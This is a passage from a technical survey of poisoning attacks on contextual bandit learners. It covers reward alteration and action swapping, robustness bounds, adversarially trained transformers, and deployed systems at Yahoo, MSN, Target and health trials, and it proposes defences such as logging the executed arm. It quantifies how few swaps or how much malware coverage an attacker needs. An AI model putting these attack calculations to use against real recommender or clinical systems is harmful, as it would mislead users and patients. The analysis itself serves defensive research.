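| MOUCB | Upper limit on swaps | $\max(\log T,A)$ | Swapped actions, withstood |
| RobustBandit | None about the budget | $\sqrt d\,(C+1)T^{3/4}+d^{3/2}CT^{1/4}$ | Altered rewards, withstood; swapped actions, captured |
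| CW-OFUL | Upper limit on $C$ | $d\sqrt T+dC$ | Altered rewards, withstood |
| Robust LinTS | Upper limit on $C$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T+d^{3/2}C$ | Altered rewards, withstood |

A learner that has very low regret when there is no attack cannot also tolerate an attacker with a large budget. He et al. prove this for attacks that alter rewards. Suppose a learner's expected regret is at most $R_T$ on every uncorrupted problem. Then an attacker with a budget of order $R_T/d$ can make the learner's expected regret linear in $T$.

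Suppose that in a problem without an attacker, $d$ arms are each worse than the best by $\Delta$. A learner with regret $R_T$ can pull these arms at most $R_T/\Delta$ times in total, so it pulls at least one of them no more than $R_T/(d\Delta)$ times. Now consider a second problem in which that arm is the best. The attacker lowers the arm's reward whenever the learner pulls it, which makes the second problem look like the first. The learner again rarely pulls the arm, so the attacker has to act only about $R_T/(d\Delta)$ times, while the learner loses reward in almost every round.

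Swapping actions cannot produce every reward this argument might require. But Liu and Lai's Proposition 1 leads to a similar conclusion for swaps when the target is never the worst arm: the better a learner does on problems without an attacker, the fewer swaps an attacker needs to steer it to the target.

CW-OFUL with $\bar C=\sqrt T$ is therefore about as robust as a learner with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ can be. To tolerate a budget of order $T^{3/4}$, a learner must have regret of at least order $dT^{3/4}$ on some uncorrupted problems. Over a million rounds, the tolerated budget would rise from about 1,000 to about 32,000, and the regret would also grow about 32-fold, ignoring constants and logarithms.

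### A tolerated budget in the three-arm example

In the three-arm example with click rewards and a million rounds, CW-OFUL has $d=3$ because it stacks three arms with one feature each. The settings are $R=½$, $L=1$, $S=\sqrt3$ and $\delta=0.1$, and He and colleagues recommend $\lambda=R^2/S^2$, which is 1/12. With $\bar C=1{,}000$, the threshold $h$ is 0.00137 and their formula for an unknown budget gives a margin factor $\beta$ of 8.5.

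As with LinUCB, the learner pulls an arm with gap $\Delta$ only while $\Delta\le2\beta/\sqrt{V_i}$, where $V_i$ is the arm's entry in the weighted matrix. It stops pulling the target once $V_i$ exceeds about 3,190 and the worst arm once it exceeds about 590. Each pull adds only $h\sqrt{V_i}$ to $V_i$, so this takes up to 82,000 pulls of the target and 35,000 of the worst arm. So with probability at least 90%, the learner pulls the best arm in at least 88% of rounds as long as the attacker stays within 1,000 units.

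If every swap replaces the best arm with the worst, 1,000 units cover 1,428 swaps. Other values of $\bar C$ give:

| Assumed budget $\bar C$ | Swaps covered | Limit on regret over a million rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 142 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 1,428 | 49,000 |
| 5,000 | 7,142 | 246,000 |

If an attack makes a learner always pull the target arm, the learner loses 300,000. The limit on losses for a learner designed to withstand 7,142 swaps is almost as high. Such limits apply even without an attack, whereas a similar argument shows that plain LinUCB loses at most about 140 in that case.

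The protection is still considerable. If the attacker always redirects to the worst arm and rewards are noise-free, plain LinUCB under the earlier click settings settles on the target after about 40 swapped actions. By the same calculation, CW-OFUL with $\bar C=1{,}000$ takes about 30,000 swaps, roughly twenty times what the guarantee covers. An attacker who intervenes in 3% of rounds would therefore still succeed.

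A learner is harder to protect on Liu and Lai's synthetic data. Their white-box attack on LinUCB used roughly 4,000 units, four times the suggested budget of $\sqrt T$. With ten arms and six features, stacking gives $Kd=60$, so the regret bound is already 60,000 before logarithmic factors.

### Learners trained against attackers

A newer approach trains the whole learning rule on examples of attacks. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, use a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It reads the history of arms and rewards and outputs its next choice. Its weights stay fixed during a run, so it learns only through the history it reads.

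The transformer trains on 200 bandit problems at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learn to lower the transformer's true reward, and the transformer learns to identify the best arm from the poisoned history. In the main tests, an attacker can alter about 40% of the rewards.

The table gives the regret over 500 rounds with five arms. In the last column, each learner faces attackers trained against its own type.

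| Learner | No attack | Under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without it | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |

In a test with linear rewards, the adversarially trained transformer had a regret of 2.5 under attack. LinUCB had 35.2, and the widened LinUCB of Ding and colleagues had 35.4.

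The robust algorithms did no better than the ordinary ones because the attacks far exceeded any budget they could tolerate. Spread evenly over five arms, the permitted change is about 1.3 per altered reward, or about 270 units over 500 rounds. When the budget is unknown, robust Thompson sampling has a guarantee only up to about 13 units over the same number of rounds.

The transformer can withstand more poisoning because it is trained on the kinds of problems and attacks it will face. The lower bound of He and colleagues applies to learners that must do well on every possible problem, whereas the transformer is trained for one family of problems. This specialized training also makes it vulnerable to unfamiliar attackers. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained it against attackers whose changes were fixed and then tested it against one that adapted to its choices, its regret rose to 88.1.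 Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

Their bandit experiments use only altered rewards, and swapped actions could be harder to recognise. A reward shifted by 1.3 stands out when true means lie between 0 and 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. About 60% of the rewards are also left unaltered. With swapped actions, every reward comes from a real arm, and the attacker can redirect every choice of a non-target arm. Adversarial training on swapped actions would be a natural next experiment, but it could not help where the poisoned history is identical to one from an unpoisoned problem with a different best arm. The learner would then need information from outside that history, such as a record of which arm the environment actually executed.

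## What deployed systems show about mismatched actions

None of the sources consulted documents an action-poisoning attack on a deployed bandit. Liu and Lai write that poisoning attacks "could possibly happen" where a network carries the decisions, but they test their attacks only in simulations. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that deployed learners are safe, because even ordinary failures in deploying them typically go unpublished, as Agarwal, Bird and colleagues note in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016). The deployment studies do describe accidents in which the executed arm differed from the chosen one.

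### The three learners in use

In the best-known test of LinUCB, Li and colleagues used logged data instead of live traffic. They replayed more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site had shown some visitors randomly chosen articles. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context. This kind of replay keeps an event only if the learner picks the article the visitor actually saw, so it cannot reveal mismatched actions.

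In early 2016, epsilon-greedy became the default method for ordering stories on the MSN homepage for logged-in users, through a Microsoft system called the Decision Service. It explored in 33% of rounds. In a two-week test on one part of the page, Agarwal and colleagues measured over 25% more clicks than with the editors' ordering.

*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the retailer Target used LinUCB to choose and order seven of 18 recommendation modules on product pages. The test covered 30% of traffic for almost two weeks, and half of those visitors saw a fixed order. Click-through rose by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app.

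Health researchers have used Thompson sampling. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a bandit that decides when to send people walking suggestions. In the Oralytics trial of 2023–24, a similar learner with a linear reward model decided twice a day whether to send each of 79 dental patients a prompt about toothbrushing. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the algorithm learned to tell when prompts help.

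These systems differ from the learners in the proofs in ways that affect an attacker. MSN kept epsilon constant, so with 20 articles, about 31% of all rounds were random choices of an article other than the attacker's target, whichever article that was. At a thousand requests per second, redirecting all of these would mean changing over 300 actions every second. Target retrains its model daily on a window of recent days, so false rewards eventually drop out. The learner must then explore again, and the attacker has to supply new false rewards throughout the attack. The total number of attacked choices therefore grows linearly, but it need not be large. For a window of a million records, the earlier LinUCB calculation implies about a thousand attacked choices at any time, or 0.1%.

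### Overrides and failed deliveries

MSN's editors sometimes override the learner's choice by locking a breaking story in place. According to Agarwal and colleagues, typical systems then log the editors' story with the probability of the article the learner had chosen. The reward is therefore recorded for the right article but with the wrong probability.

This matters for methods that estimate a policy's performance by importance weighting, which the black-box attacker also uses. Suppose there are 20 articles and epsilon is 33%. Each article that doesn't look best is then chosen with probability 0.0165. If the editors replace one of these articles with their own story and a visitor clicks, importance weighting divides the click by 0.0165 and counts it as about 61 clicks for the story. The click should count once, because the story was certain to appear.

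Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by overriding 10% of the actions in the training portion of a day of MSN data. The trained policy's estimated performance on that portion then differed from its estimated performance on the untouched test data by a factor of 3.0. With correct data, the two estimates were within 5% of each other.

Health trials have had errors in delivery itself. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report two:

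- In MiWaves, a trial to reduce cannabis use, staff removed fraudulent participants on the first day, but nobody told the learning algorithm. Its list of participants no longer matched the real one, so some people received the treatment meant for someone else. The developers fixed this within a day.
- In Oralytics, the software that passes schedules to the phones did not wait for all of them to arrive, and some participants received blank schedules. The learner was working correctly. Staff noticed the problem because only a few participants had any prompts scheduled.

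The Oralytics learner also went down on four days, and the phones of 23 or 24 participants fell back on an older schedule. This affected at most 188 of about 11,000 decisions, or 1.7%. The older schedule also came from the learner, so using it does not harm learning if the records show which schedule the phone followed. The papers describe these errors but do not estimate how they affected learning.

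Failure rates vary widely between systems, as two trials that sent text messages without a bandit show. In *Feasibility of SMS booster for alcohol reduction in injury patients in Tanzania*, researchers could confirm delivery of only 183 of 492 planned messages, mostly because programming errors stopped messages from going out. In *Development, Challenges, and Evolution of the Log2Lose Intervention for Weight Management*, more than 99% of 126,283 messages arrived. Mismatches can be very common when patients administer their own treatment. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn, 2018) cites an adherence rate of 50% for long-term therapies in developed countries.

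### Accidents compared with attacks

Accidental mismatches can affect far more rounds than an attack and still do less damage. Suppose that in the three-arm example a fault replaces the chosen arm with a randomly drawn one in 10% of rounds, and the learner credits the reward to the chosen arm. The recorded means become 0.87, 0.60 and 0.24 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Over a million rounds, the executed arm differs from the chosen one about 67,000 times, but the best arm still leads by 0.27. In the noise-free calculation used earlier, an attacker who always redirects to the worst arm needs only about 40 swaps to make LinUCB settle on the target.

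The attacker needs so few mismatched actions because it chooses which arms to spoil and leaves the target arm's record unchanged. A random fault affects all arms alike. Even a high failure rate preserves their order if every arm fails equally often and the same fallback replaces it. In a bandit version of the Tanzanian trial, for example, the differences between messages would look smaller than they are, but the best message would still look best.

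Accidents are dangerous when they affect one arm more than the others. If a fault replaced the best arm with the worst in more than three of every seven pulls, and no other arm had the problem, the learner would come to prefer the target even without an attacker. In Log2Lose, the most common delivery failure was mobile carriers marking messages as spam, possibly because of dollar signs, exclamation marks or repetitive wording. A learner choosing between differently worded messages could therefore lose one of them more often. But under 1% of messages in Log2Lose failed, far too few to reverse a ranking like the one in the example.

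### Who could swap the actions

Garcelon and colleagues write that the attack Liu and Lai describe, by an intruder on the network, "may be hardly feasible in practice" because authentication and encryption generally protect such channels. With authentication, the sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key. If someone changes the arm in transit, the code no longer matches the message and the receiver can reject it. The code must also cover the round number, or an attacker could resend an old valid message that names a different arm.

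Authentication protects the link but not the computers at either end, so the software that checks the message can still display a different action. MSN allowed editors and business rules to change what was displayed. An attacker who controls this software, whether an employee or someone who has broken into the server, could swap actions without breaking any encryption. This seems the most realistic form of the threat. The restaurant in Liu and Lai's example would rarely have such access and would find it easier to post fake reviews.

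Garcelon and colleagues consider malware on a user's device instead. They point out that malware can't easily fake a purchase, but this is little protection against action poisoning, because the attacker only has to show a worse product and let the user decline it. The attacker's difficulty is infecting enough devices. In the three-arm example with a single context, malware that replaces the best arm with the worst, and the target with the best, would have to run on more than 30% of devices before the target looked better than the best arm. If the target's true mean were 0.85, about 7% would be enough.

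### Recording the executed arm

The direct remedy is to record which arm the user actually received and credit the reward to that arm. *Instrument-Armed Bandits* (2017) studies trials in which patients may not take the treatment assigned to them, and the learner observes both the reward and the treatment applied in each round.

In the attacked round of the three-arm example, the attacker replaces the best arm with the worst after nine honest pulls of each.

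| Record after the attacked round | Reward credited to the chosen arm | Reward credited to the executed arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best arm: sum of rewards | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Best arm: $V_i$ | 11 | 10 |
| Best arm: estimate | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Worst arm: sum of rewards | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Worst arm: $V_i$ | 10 | 11 |
| Worst arm: estimate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the last column, the best arm's record has not changed, and the worst arm has gained a genuine observation. The learner will therefore choose the best arm again. To keep that arm from reaching users, the attacker has to swap the action in every such round, so the number of swaps grows linearly with the number of rounds.

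The system must record each action at the point of delivery. The Decision Service saves the chosen action and its probability at the moment of decision. This solves the problem with editors' overrides, but if someone swaps the action afterwards, the log still contains only the original choice. The system therefore needs to log both the chosen action and the delivered one, and the report of what the user received must travel through a channel the attacker cannot alter. An attacker who can rewrite that report will name the best arm, which returns the learner to the case in the first column. Engineers also cannot count on reconstructing the information later. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) warns that some trial data are permanently lost unless the system explicitly saves them.

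An honest record still leaves the attacker able to keep an arm from being tried at all. Suppose the attacker blocks the best arm from the first round, so the learner never gets a reward from it and its estimate stays at zero. With $\lambda=1$ and no noise, the number of times each learner chooses the blocked arm in a million rounds is:

| Learner | Choices the attacker must redirect |
| --- | --- |
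| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon_t=1/\sqrt t$ | about 670 |
| LinTS, $v=0.5$ | about 115,000 |
| LinUCB, click settings | nearly all of the million |

The way a learner explores does make a difference here, because LinUCB and LinTS keep trying an arm they have no data on, while epsilon-greedy tries it only in random rounds. This could matter on a site like Yahoo's front page, where editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour and new arms kept arriving with no data.

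Honest records can also leave users worse off while the attack lasts. If the attacker redirects every choice of the best arm to the worst, a LinUCB learner with honest records keeps choosing the best arm, and users get 0.2 per round. A deceived learner would have moved to the target, which gives them 0.6. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) distinguishes the value of a treatment from the value of recommending it in a workflow that may override the recommendation. Recording the executed arm helps the learner estimate the value of the treatment, but what users experience is the value of the recommendation.

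The learner therefore needs an alarm as well as an accurate record of the executed arms. Comparing the chosen and executed arms exposes every swap, and an arm that the learner often chooses but users never receive should stand out quickly. Trella and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the system will do when it detects a fault. In MiWaves, if the learner could not assign a treatment, the surrounding software sent a prompt with probability ½. A bandit under attack would need a fallback that does not pass through the compromised software.

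Even a correct record of the executed arm can mislead if the reason for the mismatch also affects the reward. Reid (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, calls such information "a two-edged sword". For example, if patients skip a drug when they already feel well, the outcomes recorded for "no drug" will come from healthier people and make skipping the drug look better than it is. An attacker could exploit this by executing the target arm only for users it knows click often, provided the learner's context does not include the information that identifies them.
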